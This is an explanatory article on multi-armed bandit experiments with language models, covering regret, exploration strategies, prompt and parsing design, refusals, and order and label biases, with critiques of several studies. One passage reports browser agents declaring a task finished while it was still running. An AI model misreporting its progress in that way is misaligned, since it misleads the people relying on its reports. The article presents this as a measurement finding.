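# Multi-armed bandit experiments on language models: measuring change and consistency across repeated choices

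## What a bandit experiment is and what it asks of a language model

A multi-armed bandit experiment tests repeated choice under uncertainty. A person, an animal or a computer program picks one of a few options, receives a payoff, and picks again, often for a hundred rounds or more. The chooser isn't told what the options are worth and can only find out by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A multi-armed bandit is a row of these machines that look alike but pay differently. Statisticians and psychologists had used the set-up for decades before researchers began running it on large language models in about 2022. These models are programs trained to continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

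Bandit experiments are useful because a sequence of choices gives information that a single answer doesn't. A model that picks option A eighty times in a hundred may do so because A gave higher rewards, because A was listed first, or because of what A was about. An experimenter who controls the rewards, order and wording may be able to find out which.

### The problem and its score

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, a textbook by Aleksandrs Slivkins (2019 edition), describes the standard version, the stochastic bandit. The chooser has K options, called arms, and T trials, where T is called the horizon. Each arm has a probability distribution of rewards that stays the same throughout the run. In the simplest case the reward is either 1 or 0, so an arm's mean reward, μ(a), fully describes its distribution. The chooser does not know these means. On each trial it picks one arm and sees only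 that arm's reward.

The task is difficult because the chooser sees only the reward of the arm it picks. If it saw every arm's payoff, it would learn equally fast whatever it picked. Instead, it has to use a trial to learn about an arm, and if that arm turns out to be poor, it has given up the chance to pick a better one on that trial. This is known as the tradeoff between exploration (trying arms to learn about them) and exploitation (taking the arm that looks best so far). Other versions of the task don't assume constant payoffs. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) distinguishes non-stationary bandits, whose reward distributions change over time, from adversarial ones.

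The usual score is regret, the expected reward that a chooser gives up by not taking the best arm every time:

R(T) = T × μ(best) − the sum of μ(aₜ) over trials t = 1 to T,

where aₜ is the arm chosen on trial t. Suppose arm A pays one point with probability 0.6, arm B pays one point with probability 0.4, and a run lasts 100 trials. Choosing A throughout earns 60 points on average. A chooser that takes B on 30 trials gives up 0.2 points each time, a regret of 6. Tossing a coin on every trial gives an expected regret of 10, and never leaving B gives 20.

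Regret uses the arms' true means, which only the experimenter knows, and ignores the points actually scored. Chance alone gives the total score of a 100-trial run a standard deviation of about 5 points, nearly as much as the regret of 6 in the example, so the score from one run is a poor guide to the quality of its choices. Chance can also mislead the chooser, since after five tries of each arm, the worse arm B is ahead in about 17% of runs and tied in another 20%.

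### Four reference strategies

Researchers compare a model's choices with those of simple algorithms whose behaviour is well understood.

- Greedy tries each arm once and from then on takes the arm with the highest average reward so far.
- Epsilon-greedy does the same on most trials but, with a small probability ε, picks an arm at random.
- Upper confidence bound (UCB) adds to each arm's average a bonus that shrinks as tries of that arm accumulate, and takes the arm with the highest sum.
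- Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's possible mean, draws one value from each distribution, and takes the arm with the highest draw.

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, use UCB and Thompson sampling as the competent baselines and greedy as the one known to fail. In the example of 0.6 against 0.4, there is a 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 probability that the first try of A loses and the first try of B wins. Greedy then never returns to A, however long the run, because A's average stays at zero while B's can fall but never reaches zero. Epsilon-greedy can return to A because it sometimes picks at random, but its random picks keep losing points for the whole run. With ε = 0.1, half of the random picks land on B, which loses about one point per 100 trials even after the averages have settled in the right order. The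 survey *Online Learning* (2018) accordingly gives a regret that grows in proportion to the length of the run.

UCB explores more selectively. The bonus in Slivkins's textbook is √(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of times the arm has been tried. Suppose T = 100, and A has averaged 0.6 over 40 tries while B has averaged 0.4 over 10. A scores 0.6 + 0.48 = 1.08 and B scores 0.4 + 0.96 = 1.36, so UCB picks B despite its lower average because B has been tried less. Psychologists call this directed exploration. Random exploration is their term for trying other arms only because choices are noisy, as with epsilon-greedy.

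### What can change when the weights do not

A person's memories change over a hundred trials, but in the usual set-up a language model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout. Only the prompt changes. Krishnamurthy and colleagues put the task description and the full history of choices and rewards into the prompt, and update nothing else. When a model's answers change because of its prompt in this way, the change is called in-context learning.

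On trial 1 the model receives only instructions, while on trial 21 it receives the same instructions and a record of twenty choices with their payoffs. A change in behaviour can only mean that the probability of choosing A differs between these two prompts. If the experimenter deletes the record, the model is back at trial 1. The experimenter can also write a record of choices the model never made, and it will affect the next choice exactly as a genuine record with the same text would. "Learning" in a bandit run is therefore shorthand for saying that the model's next choice depends on the outcomes in the prompt.

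It is therefore important to distinguish two designs that people often confuse. In a fresh-conversation design, the experimenter asks the same question, such as "Choose A or B", in 100 new conversations. If the model answers A in 80 of them, its probability of choosing A with an empty history is roughly 0.8 (provided no memory feature carries text from one conversation to the next). This measures how stable the answer is, but not how the model learns, because the model never receives a payoff. A model that always gives the same answer might still switch after a single loss, and one that answers at random might learn quickly.

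In a sequential design, one run lasts 100 trials and every prompt shows the earlier choices and payoffs. Eighty choices of A could now come from a model that began by choosing A about half the time and ended by choosing it almost every time. The overall share doesn't show this change, but the order of the choices and the model's response to each win and loss do. If the question is repeated within one conversation without the payoffs, the prompt still contains the model's own earlier answers, and any drift is a reaction to them.

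Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, also affects the two designs differently. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token. A hundred identical prompts therefore produce the same answer each time, apart from small numerical irregularities, and count as only one observation. A sequential run at temperature 0 can still vary because the payoffs are random and each one changes the next prompt.

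An experimenter can combine the designs by writing one fixed history, placing it in many fresh conversations, and recording the model's next choice in each. The share of these choices that are A estimates how likely the model is to choose A given that history. Because the history is fixed, the model's own early choices don't affect which payoffs it is shown.

### A minimal model of learning from reward

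To say how strongly choices respond to payoffs, researchers describe them with a small mathematical model. Such models join a learning rule, which turns outcomes into estimated values, to a choice rule, which turns values into choices; Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, trace both parts to research on human subjects. In the basic version each arm a has an estimated value Q(a), which starts at zero. After a trial on which arm a pays reward r,

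Q(a) moves to Q(a) + α × (r − Q(a)).

The term in brackets is the surprise, the gap between the reward and the estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gap which one outcome closes. The value of the unchosen arm stays put. With two arms, the probability of choosing A is the logistic function of the difference in values:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (Q(A) − Q(B)))).

Here β, the inverse temperature, sets how strictly choices follow the values. At β = 0 every option is equally likely to be chosen, and at very high β even a tiny difference in value decides the choice. The researcher estimates β from the choices, so it is separate from the sampling temperature, which is a setting on the language model.

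Suppose A wins three times in a row and α is 0.1. The first win raises Q(A) from 0 to 0.1. The second adds a tenth of the remaining 0.9, which gives 0.19, and the third adds a tenth of the remaining 0.81, which gives 0.271.

| Wins on A so far | Q(A) | P(A) at β = 1 | P(A) at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.57 | 0.94 |

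The two right-hand columns use the same learned estimates. An observer would see the β = 10 chooser shift clearly towards A within three trials, but would see almost no change in the β = 1 chooser and might wrongly conclude that the payoffs had no effect. More trials do not close this gap. If the estimates eventually settle at the true means of 0.6 and 0.4, the β = 1 chooser still takes A only 55% of the time, compared with 88% for the β = 10 chooser. A single loss also changes the estimates and choices only slightly. If the fourth trial on A pays nothing, Q(A) falls from 0.271 to 0.244, and at β = 10 the probability of choosing A falls from 0.94 to 0.92.

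The size of β depends on the units of reward. If payoffs are 0 and 100 instead of 0 and 1, a β of 0.1 gives the same choices as a β of 10 does in the table. Researchers estimate α and β from the recorded sequence and often add terms for other influences, such as a tendency to repeat the last choice. The model summarizes choices, and using it does not assume that anything inside the network stores a Q or computes a surprise.

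### From mazes to GPT-3

William R. Thompson posed the bandit problem in 1933 with medical trials in mind. A trial that follows a fixed plan keeps giving patients a drug even after it looks inferior. In the 1950s, Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied mice that had to turn left or right in a T-shaped maze without knowing which end held food. They then studied people playing a machine with two levers. Psychologists have since settled on tasks with two to four arms. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks*, a study of how people explore, lists the two-armed bandit, the restless bandit and the Horizon task among the most common.

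The Horizon task, which Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014, begins each run with four forced trials, on which the experimenter dictates the choice. The participant sees either two payoffs from each arm or one from one arm and three from the other, and then makes either one or six free choices. "Horizon" refers to this number of free choices, not to the total number of trials T. Trying the lesser-known arm provides information that can improve later choices, so it is useful when six choices remain but not when only one does. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* therefore measures directed exploration as the rise in choices of the less-seen arm when more choices remain, and random exploration as the corresponding rise in choices of the arm with the lower average. In that study, magnetic stimulation of a frontal brain region affected directed but not random exploration, which is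 a reason to treat them as separate processes in people.

Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave this task to a language model. Theirs is the earliest of the bandit studies that Zhang and colleagues compare with their own. They had first given GPT-3 twelve one-off puzzles from psychology textbooks. It gave a correct or typically human answer to all of them, but the puzzles may have been in its training text, and reordering the four cards in one famous puzzle changed its answer. A bandit with freshly generated payoffs avoids the problem of training text, and a model can beat chance on it only by using the payoffs in the prompt.

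Binz and Schulz ran 3,200 simulations at temperature 0, as much data as ten human participants would supply. GPT-3's mean regret, averaged over choices, was 2.72, against 3.24 for people. Its first free choice depended on the difference in average reward between the arms (regression coefficient 0.18 ± 0.01). The number of choices remaining had no detectable effect on whether it picked the less-seen arm (−0.15 ± 0.27), whereas people show a clear positive effect. GPT-3 thus did well with no sign of directed exploration. The longer runs suggest that this was possible because, with six free choices at most, early exploration has little time to improve later rewards. In those runs, people started with higher regret than GPT-3, improved more, and finished slightly lower, though not significantly so.

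Binz and Schulz interpret the effect of reward difference as a rudimentary form of random exploration. That label calls for caution, because at temperature 0 the model makes no random draws. When GPT-3 chose the lower-reward arm, that was a fixed response to the prompt, and it counts as noise only in the regression.

These results are now dated as evidence about language models. Zhang and colleagues tested newer models on other bandit tasks and found more directed exploration when the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing. But the problem of interpreting choices like GPT-3's remains. In a preprint of the same paper, Binz and Schulz (2022) report that GPT-3 strongly favoured whichever arm it had seen more often in the forced trials, even without a reason to. They suspect that training was partly responsible, because in ordinary text a phrase that has just occurred, such as "Option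 F", is likely to occur again. The published version adds that GPT-3 favoured the more familiar arm more strongly when the story changed from a casino to investment funds, although the labels F and J and the structure of the payoffs stayed the same.

### Three explanations for one pattern

Suppose one arm is "write a short poem", the other is "sort a list of invoices", and a model picks the poem on 80 of 100 trials. The model may have a fixed bias towards whichever option is listed first, carries the label A, or was chosen on the previous trial, regardless of reward or content. It could also have learned from reward: if the poem happened to win more often early on, a difference in estimated value of only 0.14 would produce a choice rate of 0.80 at β = 10. Or the model may prefer what the poem option describes, and lean towards it wherever it is listed and, within limits, whatever the reward.

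The 80% share fits each of these explanations equally well, but they predict different choices when the experimenter changes the task. If the poem moves to second place under the label B, a bias towards first place or the label A favours the invoices. If the reward for the invoices rises, a model that learns from reward should choose them more often. If a different task replaces the poem while the order, labels and rewards stay the same, only a preference for content gives the model a reason to choose differently. More than one of these influences can operate in the same run, and it is then useful to measure how much extra reward it takes to outweigh a label or a subject.

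## How one trial is run: the prompt, the history and the answer

In a bandit trial, the language model only continues a text. An ordinary program writes the prompt, reads the answer, draws the payoff and keeps the record. Each of these steps can affect the model's choices.

### The loop

Before a run, the experimenter fixes the arms' payoff probabilities, which never appear in the prompt. The program then repeats five steps until the run ends.

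1. It writes a prompt with the instructions, the record of earlier choices and outcomes, and a request for the next choice.
2. It sends the prompt to the model and receives some text.
3. It looks for the name of an arm in that text, a step that programmers call parsing.
4. It draws a random payoff for that arm.
5. It adds the choice and the payoff to the record.

On trial 4 of a 100-trial run, the prompt might read:

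> You will open one of two boxes, K or M, 100 times. Each time, the box you open either holds a token or is empty. Collect as many tokens as you can.
>
> 1: K, token
> 2: K, empty
> 3: M, token
>
> This is round 4. Reply with K or M and nothing else.

Suppose the model replies "M", and box M gives a token with probability 0.4. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, adds "4: M, token" to the history if the number is below 0.4 and "4: M, empty" if it isn't, and then writes the prompt for trial 5. If the program draws the outcomes of both boxes for all 100 trials in advance, it can use the same outcomes for two models.

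### What goes into the record

The example shows a raw history, with one line per trial. Krishnamurthy and colleagues compared this format with a summary that gives each arm's number of plays and average reward. A summary prevents the model from making counting errors, and it was part of the only set-up in which GPT-4 explored well. But it also does some of the task for the model, and it discards the order of events, so five wins followed by five losses look the same as five wins alternating with five losses. An experimenter who wants to know how the model reacts to its latest loss, or to payoffs that reverse, therefore needs the raw history.

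On each trial, the program can either rebuild the prompt with the full record of choices and outcomes, or continue a single chat and send only the newest outcome. In a continuing chat, the model's earlier replies stay in the prompt, including any explanations. Thirty replies of "K" in a row may make another "K" more likely, regardless of the rewards it has produced. Rebuilding the prompt reduces this influence, although the earlier choices still appear in the record.

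The record can also include the payoff of the arm the model didn't choose. This is a useful control because it removes the need to explore. If a model sees both payoffs on every trial and still picks the poorer arm, its problem is in using the record rather than in exploring.

In *TextBandit*, Lim, Damerla and colleagues (2025) described outcomes to the models only in words, such as "Slot machine 1 won", and rebuilt the prompt on each trial. In the two-armed version, machine 1 won with probability 0.30 and machine 2 with probability 0.65. Four small open models each played 500 runs of 25 trials and had to answer without reasoning first. Qwen3-4B chose the better machine on 89.2% of trials, Qwen3-8B on 37.5%, Llama-3.1-8B on 31.6% and Phi-2 on 25.4%. Lim and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-4B learned from language alone and did much better than the standard algorithms. The best of those algorithms,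 Thompson sampling, scored 51.1%.

Both conclusions are doubtful. The better arm was always machine 2, so a model with a habit of answering "2" would score well without learning anything. The other three models scored below the 50% expected from random choice, as a model with a habit of answering "1" would. Swapping the payoffs in half of the runs would have distinguished habit from learning.

The comparison with the algorithms also seems to mix different tasks. Lim and colleagues report a score of 31.8% for random choice, which is far too low for two arms but close to the 32.1% expected on average over versions with two, three, four and five arms. If all the algorithms' scores are averages over these versions, they should be compared with Qwen3-4B's average of 44.6%, which is below Thompson sampling's score. With five arms, the model chose the best one on only 6.5% of trials, while guessing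 would give 20%. The prompt did contain numbers, because its worked example gave win rates in percent.

### What the instructions add

Only some prompts state the horizon, the number of rounds to be played. The prompt that Zhang and colleagues print in the online appendix to *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* gives it as 300, while the prompt in Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, gives no number. Whether exploring is still worthwhile depends on how many rounds remain, so a failure to explore is harder to call a mistake when the prompt leaves the horizon out. Stating the horizon also lets the experimenter change the stated number of rounds while keeping the record the same, and so make the same comparison as in the Horizon task.

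The cover story can matter too. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three models the same payoffs under three stories, with random strings as arm labels. They scaled regret so that 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst. OLMo-3.1-32B had a regret of 0.29 when the prompt said it was solving a multi-armed bandit, and 0.47 when the prompt said it was choosing farm fields or recommending clothes. Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a regret of 0.15 or 0.16 under all three stories. Each condition had only 10 runs, so the size of OLMo's difference is uncertain.

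The prompt also affected regret in *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026), where a model predicted rewards for a separate algorithm that chose the arms. When the prompt asked what reward an arm would have produced, regret was 35, slightly worse than the 32 of the algorithm alone. A prompt that asked whether a particular user would click a particular article lowered regret by 9 points. The paper attributes the whole change to the wording, but the second prompt also asked about all the arms at once, which may account for some of it.

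One way to find out which parts of a prompt matter is to remove them. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, did this with models that they had further trained on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by people in 160 psychology experiments. The models' task was to predict each participant's next choice. Oh and Gobet measured how much of this ability survived when they cut the prompt down:

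R = (ln k − L(reduced)) / (ln k − L(full)).

Here k is the number of response options and L is the average prediction loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the choice the person made. Giving every option the same probability results in a loss of ln k, so R is 1 if the loss does not rise and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. With two options, for example, ln k is 0.693. If the loss rises from 0.40 to 0.45, R is 0.243 / 0.293, or 0.83.

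| What the prompt still contained | R, averaged over 8 models and 27 experiments |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Past choices and the layout of each trial, with fillers such as "some points" for what people saw and earned | −0.12 |
| Past choices only | −0.26 |

The last two versions also kept a minimal statement of the available responses. Removing the instructions made predictions only slightly worse, but hiding what participants saw and earned made them worse than guessing, so the models were doing more than continuing a pattern of past choices. The figures don't apply to a chat model that makes its own choices, because these models were predicting people's behaviour and many of the experiments weren't bandits. The method can still be used on a chat model, because if its choices stay the same when fillers replace the payoffs, it wasn't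 using the payoffs.

### How the model gives its answer

Zhang and colleagues ended their prompt by either allowing the model to think out loud or telling it to give only a number. In the two-armed task, this hardly changed how often models exploited. The rates were 0.90 against 0.92 for ChatGPT, 0.91 both ways for Gemini, and 0.91 against 0.90 for DeepSeek. But the average can stay the same even if a model explores on different trials. In one answer they print, Gemini calculates averages of −7 and −5.67, then picks the arm with the lower average. Its written reason, that it has tried that arm less, describes directed exploration but may not be what produced the choice.

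The model can also be prompted for a probability distribution, such as "K 70%, M 30%", from which the program draws the choice at random. Krishnamurthy and colleagues included this option because a model might be able to work out how often to explore but be unable to randomise its own answers.

An experimenter who has access to the model's token probabilities doesn't need to ask the model how confident it is. AutoResearch's *Bandit Task with Model Confidence*, a published code example, has a model produce a single token and stores that token's probability with the choice. This distinguishes a choice of K made with probability 0.55 from one made with probability 0.99. Storing the probabilities of both arms is better, because the experimenter can then calculate each arm's share of the valid answers. If K has 0.6, M has 0.3 and all other tokens share 0.1, K's share is 0.67. If the model reasons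 before answering, these probabilities depend on the reasoning it has just written, so they are a poor measure of how often it would choose K across repeated runs with the same record.

At a sampling temperature above 0, a model may switch arms only because its output is sampled randomly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested temperatures 0 and 1, but they didn't use temperature 1 when the model was asked to state a distribution over the arms, because that would have mixed two sources of randomness.

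### Answers that name no arm

Some replies don't contain a usable choice. The model may refuse, add a comment or name both arms. A lenient parser that takes the first arm label it finds will wrongly record M for "Not M again, so K". A strict parser can reject answers whose meaning is clear.

Wang and colleagues allowed one token per answer. They counted anything other than X or Y as a loss and kept it in the analysis. With arms that gave a reward 75% and 25% of the time, Gemini-2.5 earned 74.2 rewards per 100 trials under the strictest sampling settings and 50.1 under the loosest. They attribute the drop to about 2% invalid answers, but two invalid answers in 100 can directly account for at most two lost rewards, so most of the drop must have another cause. The model took the better arm on only 65% of trials under the loose settings, which would give about 57 rewards. The published figures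 don't explain the gap between 57 and 50.1.

Leaving out invalid answers is safe only if they are equally likely for both arms. Suppose K is a harmless writing task and M is one that the model sometimes declines. The model leans towards each on half of the trials, but refuses on 40% of those where it leans towards M. In 100 trials this gives 50 choices of K, 30 of M and 20 refusals. If the experimenter drops the refusals, K's share is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, and an even split looks like a preference for K. Asking again until the model gives a valid answer produces the same 62.5%, provided each attempt is independent. Counting refusals as losses can be worse, because a loss in the record may change later choices. Reporting all three counts is safer, because they show that M's share would have been between 30% and 50% if the model had never refused.

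In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) used a task in which a model divides points between its own group and another. Refusal rates differed between conditions, and they fell sharply when Bose added one sentence describing the model as agreeable or disagreeable. Bose recorded refusals as a separate outcome. Comparing only the valid answers would have left out a different share of trials in each condition.

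### When the model recognises the task

Bandit problems are common in textbooks, so a model may recognise one and follow a strategy it has read about, such as trying every arm and then sticking with the best. It would still be responding to payoffs, but it might not do so if it failed to recognise another task with the same structure. OLMo had lower regret when the prompt called the task a bandit, which is consistent with this concern.

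To test for recognition of a classic experiment, Bose varied whether the prompt named the experiment and whether it used the textbook material or an invented equivalent. In the Asch conformity experiment, a group unanimously gives an obviously wrong answer about the length of some lines. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B never followed the group in 120 trials. When the prompt did name it, the model followed the group 83.3% of the time, or 39.2% if strings of symbols replaced the lines. Two Llama models followed the group close to 0% of the time in every version. It isn't clear that recognition caused the effect in gpt-oss-120B, since the words "conformity experiment" may have worked as an instruction to conform.

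Other studies found smaller effects. In *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), paraphrasing or anonymising the material of two studies changed models' scores for imitating human participants by at most 5.2 percentage points. Models that usually identified the Trust Game, a standard economics experiment, still didn't behave like its participants. *CogGym* (2026) reports that open-weight models could name the paper an experiment came from 0.11% of the time and proprietary models 3.26%, and that recognition didn't seem to affect how well models matched human data. However, a model can recognise a bandit task without knowing the title of any paper that used it.

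Changing only the labels does little to disguise a familiar task. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a minor variation on such a task may still count as one the model has already seen. Changing the rules so that the usual strategy fails disguises the task better. For example, each box's payoff could fall every time the model opens it. A model that responds to the payoffs should then keep switching boxes. If it settles on one box after ten trials, it is following a memorised strategy or a habit.

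### Bandits on a web page

In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models take ten behavioural experiments in a web browser, as online participants do. Software called Browser-Use sent the model screenshots and a list of the page's buttons, and turned the model's replies into clicks and keypresses. One experiment was a bandit whose arms were tiles on a grid, played in 11 blocks of ten clicks. Four inexpensive models did every experiment ten times, for a total of 400 sessions.

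Only 167 of the 400 sessions passed all five completion checks. In 191 of the 233 failures, the model declared the task finished while the experiment was still running. A script that pressed random keys completed every session, so finishing isn't evidence of good choices, and failing to finish is little evidence of how a model learns. Fernandez and colleagues therefore skipped any behavioural test for which a session had too little data, and gave the session zero on this part only if no test was possible. Qwen3-VL came last when all its sessions were counted (26.4 points out of 100), but third when only the 41 sessions with enough data were counted (48.3). A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a higher average completion score (0.96 against 0.75), though it did each experiment only once.

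Scores on a test of spotting fraudulent emails fell by 49% without the screenshots, even though the model still had the emails as text. A bandit score from a web page thus reflects both the quality of the model's choices and its ability to operate the page.

### Programming interface or chat window

Most bandit studies send prompts through a programming interface (API). The experimenter writes the instructions, can often set the temperature and maximum answer length, can usually request a specific model version, and starts every run with an empty history. A consumer chat window offers much less control. The company adds hidden instructions, a memory feature may carry text from one chat into the next, and the model can change without notice. Ten chats that look like fresh runs may therefore share information or come from different models.

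*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) treats the answers that hosted models give through an API as independent, but its only basis for this is the providers' documentation. An experimenter who runs an open model locally controls the full prompt and knows that the weights haven't changed.

The number of queries is another reason to avoid the chat window. A condition with 20 runs of 100 trials takes 2,000 queries, and testing each change to the prompt takes another 2,000. Runs can go in parallel, but the trials within a run can't, because each prompt depends on the previous outcome. A raw history also makes the prompt longer with each trial, so over 100 trials the model processes 4,950 lines of past outcomes in total. Krishnamurthy and colleagues needed about 200,000 queries to test GPT-3.5 with 48 combinations of prompt and temperature. GPT-4 cost about ten times as much, and for their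 main comparison they could afford only ten combinations with ten runs each.

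## Arms that pay the same: order, labels and repetition

If both arms pay with the same probability, the model's expected reward is the same and its regret is zero whether it alternates, picks at random or always chooses the first arm. This makes equal payoffs the control condition of a bandit experiment. Since the payoffs don't differ, a consistent preference for one arm must come from the order of the arms in the prompt, their labels or content, a lucky win early in the run, or the model copying its own earlier answers.

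When two arms pay the same, a run spent almost entirely on one arm is no evidence of a bias towards that arm. Suppose both arms pay one point with probability 0.25, and the greedy strategy, which ignores labels and positions, plays them. Greedy stays permanently with the first arm to pay unless its first tries of both arms win, which happens in only 1 run out of 16. In the other 15, it is equally likely to end up on either arm. Across many runs, a bias would put the same arm ahead clearly more than half of the time.

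### One-arm runs in three models

Wang and colleagues ran this control on DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5, all since replaced by newer models. Each model played 200 runs of 100 trials under each of four sampling settings. The prompt described a space explorer choosing between Planet X and Planet Y, each of which had gold on 25% of visits.

| Model | Runs with at least 80% of choices on one arm | Switches after a loss | Average share of X (standard deviation across runs) |
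|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 97% | 3% | 0.50 (0.45) |
| Gemini-2.5 | 95% | 3% | 0.61 (0.44) |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.55 (0.40) |

The first two columns are for temperature 0. About 75 trials in a run end in a loss, so a 3% switching rate means only about two switches after a loss per run. DeepSeek's share of X is balanced on average across runs, but the standard deviation shows that it isn't balanced within them. If every run had stayed on one arm, with half of the runs on each, the standard deviation would be 0.50. For people, Wang and colleagues report an average of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 0.18, so most people divided their choices between the arms.

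Wang and colleagues conclude that the models turn a small position bias into a persistent choice. The models almost always started with X, but DeepSeek finished on Y about as often as on X, and GPT-4.1's tilt towards X is within the margin of error. Only Gemini's tilt is clearly larger than the margin (11 points, with a margin of 6), and it disappeared at the highest temperature. It may also be due to the label rather than the position, because the planet listed first in the instructions was always called X. Early luck can explain most of the one-arm runs, since a greedy strategy would produce them at about the same rate.

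The paper also reports that temperature and top-p made little difference. Top-p limits sampling to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. The four settings were temperature 0 with top-p 0.5, temperature 1 with top-p 0.5, temperature 1 with top-p 1, and temperature 2 with top-p 1. When a model has only two plausible answers, one of them nearly always has a probability of at least 0.5, and a top-p of 0.5 then excludes the other. The model therefore almost always gives the more probable answer under both of the first two settings, so the four settings amount to three distinct tests.

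Temperature 2 had some effect. DeepSeek switched after 9% of wins and, once the opening trials were over, after about 15% of losses. Adding noise to a nearly certain choice would produce roughly this result. Doubling the temperature halves the log-odds, so a model that repeats its choice with probability 0.99 at temperature 1 still repeats it with probability 0.91 at temperature 2. Most runs stayed lopsided, with a standard deviation of 0.37 in DeepSeek's share of X.

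### How one early win becomes a habit

To explain the one-arm runs, Wang and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices. The typical learning rate α was low, between 0.09 and 0.22 depending on the language model and setting. The inverse temperature β was just under 5, the highest value the fit allowed. They argue that slow learning and nearly deterministic choice together lock in whatever happens early.

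The table gives an example in which X wins on its first try and then loses three times in a row, while Y remains untried with an estimated value of 0. Each entry is the probability of choosing X again.

| Outcomes of X so far | α = 0.15, β = 5 | α = 0.15, β = 30 | α = 0.9, β = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Win, loss | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Win, loss, loss | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
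| Win, loss, loss, loss | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.51 |

A lasting habit needs both a low α and a high β. In the middle column, a single win is enough to keep the model on X through three losses, because each loss removes only 15% of X's estimated value and the high β makes the model almost certain to choose X even when its advantage is small. X's value can't fall below 0, which is Y's value until the model tries Y, and the next win on X raises X's value again. With α = 0.9, two losses remove almost the whole advantage, and the model soon chooses at random.

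However, the fitted values, shown in the β = 5 column, don't reproduce the models' behavior. At low temperatures the models almost never switched after a win, but under the fitted values they would switch about a third of the time after a first win (assuming rewards were coded as 0 and 1, as the published totals suggest). Even if X's estimate settled at its true mean of 0.25, the probability of choosing X over an untried Y would be only 0.78.

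A β estimate at its upper limit shows only that a larger β would fit the data better or that the fit omits something, such as a tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of its outcome. Wang and colleagues interpret the near-maximum β as genuine determinism, but they acknowledge that adding a term for repetition might change the result. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) includes such a term by adding a constant to the log-odds of the previous action. If that constant is 3, a chooser with two arms repeats its last choice 95% of the time without learning anything.

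### Separating order from label

To find out whether a model picks K because it comes first or because of its label, the experimenter has to swap the order. This is called counterbalancing. Suppose two boxes, K and M, pay equally, and the experimenter looks only at the first trial, before any payoff. One hundred fresh prompts name K first and another hundred name M first. The invented results are:

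| | Comes first | Comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| M | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Average | 70% | 30% | |

When the prompt names K first, the model chooses K 80% of the time and M 20%. When it names M first, the model chooses M 60% of the time and K 40%. An experimenter who had used only the first order would have reported an 80% preference for K. The row averages show that the model chooses K 10 points more often than an even split, and the column averages show that it chooses the first-named arm 20 points more often. If the answers are independent, each average has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance would not readily produce either effect.

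Both averages are necessary. A model that always takes the first box chooses K in 50% of the counterbalanced prompts, so it looks neutral if the experimenter checks only the labels. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) discusses this problem in experiments where a model picks the better of two texts. Across 27 experimental runs, the rate of choosing the first text ranged from 11% to 92%. In a median of 40% of the comparisons, the model chose the same position in both orders. GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same comparison on the same day, so an order bias measured once may not hold for a later experiment.

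If the arms also differ in content or payoff, the experiment needs more versions. With a poem and a pile of invoices as the arms, the experimenter varies which task is called K, which comes first and which has the higher payoff, making eight versions. To measure the effect of order, the experimenter should usually keep it fixed within each run. Shuffling the order on every trial instead keeps a position bias from building into a preference for one arm, because the arm that comes first varies between trials.

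### How large the order effect is

*Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random* (Daniel Alonso, 2026), a self-published, single-author study from Crow Tech, applied this kind of swap to 42 models. The models chose between two ordinary words, such as "sweet" and "bitter", with no payoffs and no history. Of 48,316 valid answers, 60.4% named the first word, but that figure includes prompts with an extra sentence meant to favour one of the words. Without such sentences, the models picked the first word 75.8% of the time in the original order and 59.3% of the time after the swap. The average of these two rates is about 17.5 points above an even split, which is the effect of order. Half the difference between them, about 8 points, is the effect of preferring the words that came first in the original pairs.

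Individual models varied widely around these averages. LFM2-24B-A2B, a small model from Liquid AI, chose the first word 82.4% of the time and had almost no preference between words. GPT-5.4 chose the second word 65.2% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview was nearly neutral about position but had strong preferences between words. Across all the models, "sweet" beat "bitter" 90.7% of the time, while "triangle" and "oval" split exactly evenly. Alonso takes the even split as evidence that neutrality is possible, but it could also come from models that chose by position alone or from opposite preferences that cancelled out.

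Context could outweigh these preferences. Placing a sentence about coffee served without milk before the question raised the share of "bitter" from 10.1% to 99.8%. An equal-payoff control therefore has to use the same cover story as the main experiment. The study didn't fix which company ran each open model. Llama 3.3 70B had a first-word rate of 68.3% on one company's servers and 76.0% on another's, so some differences between models may come from the hosting.

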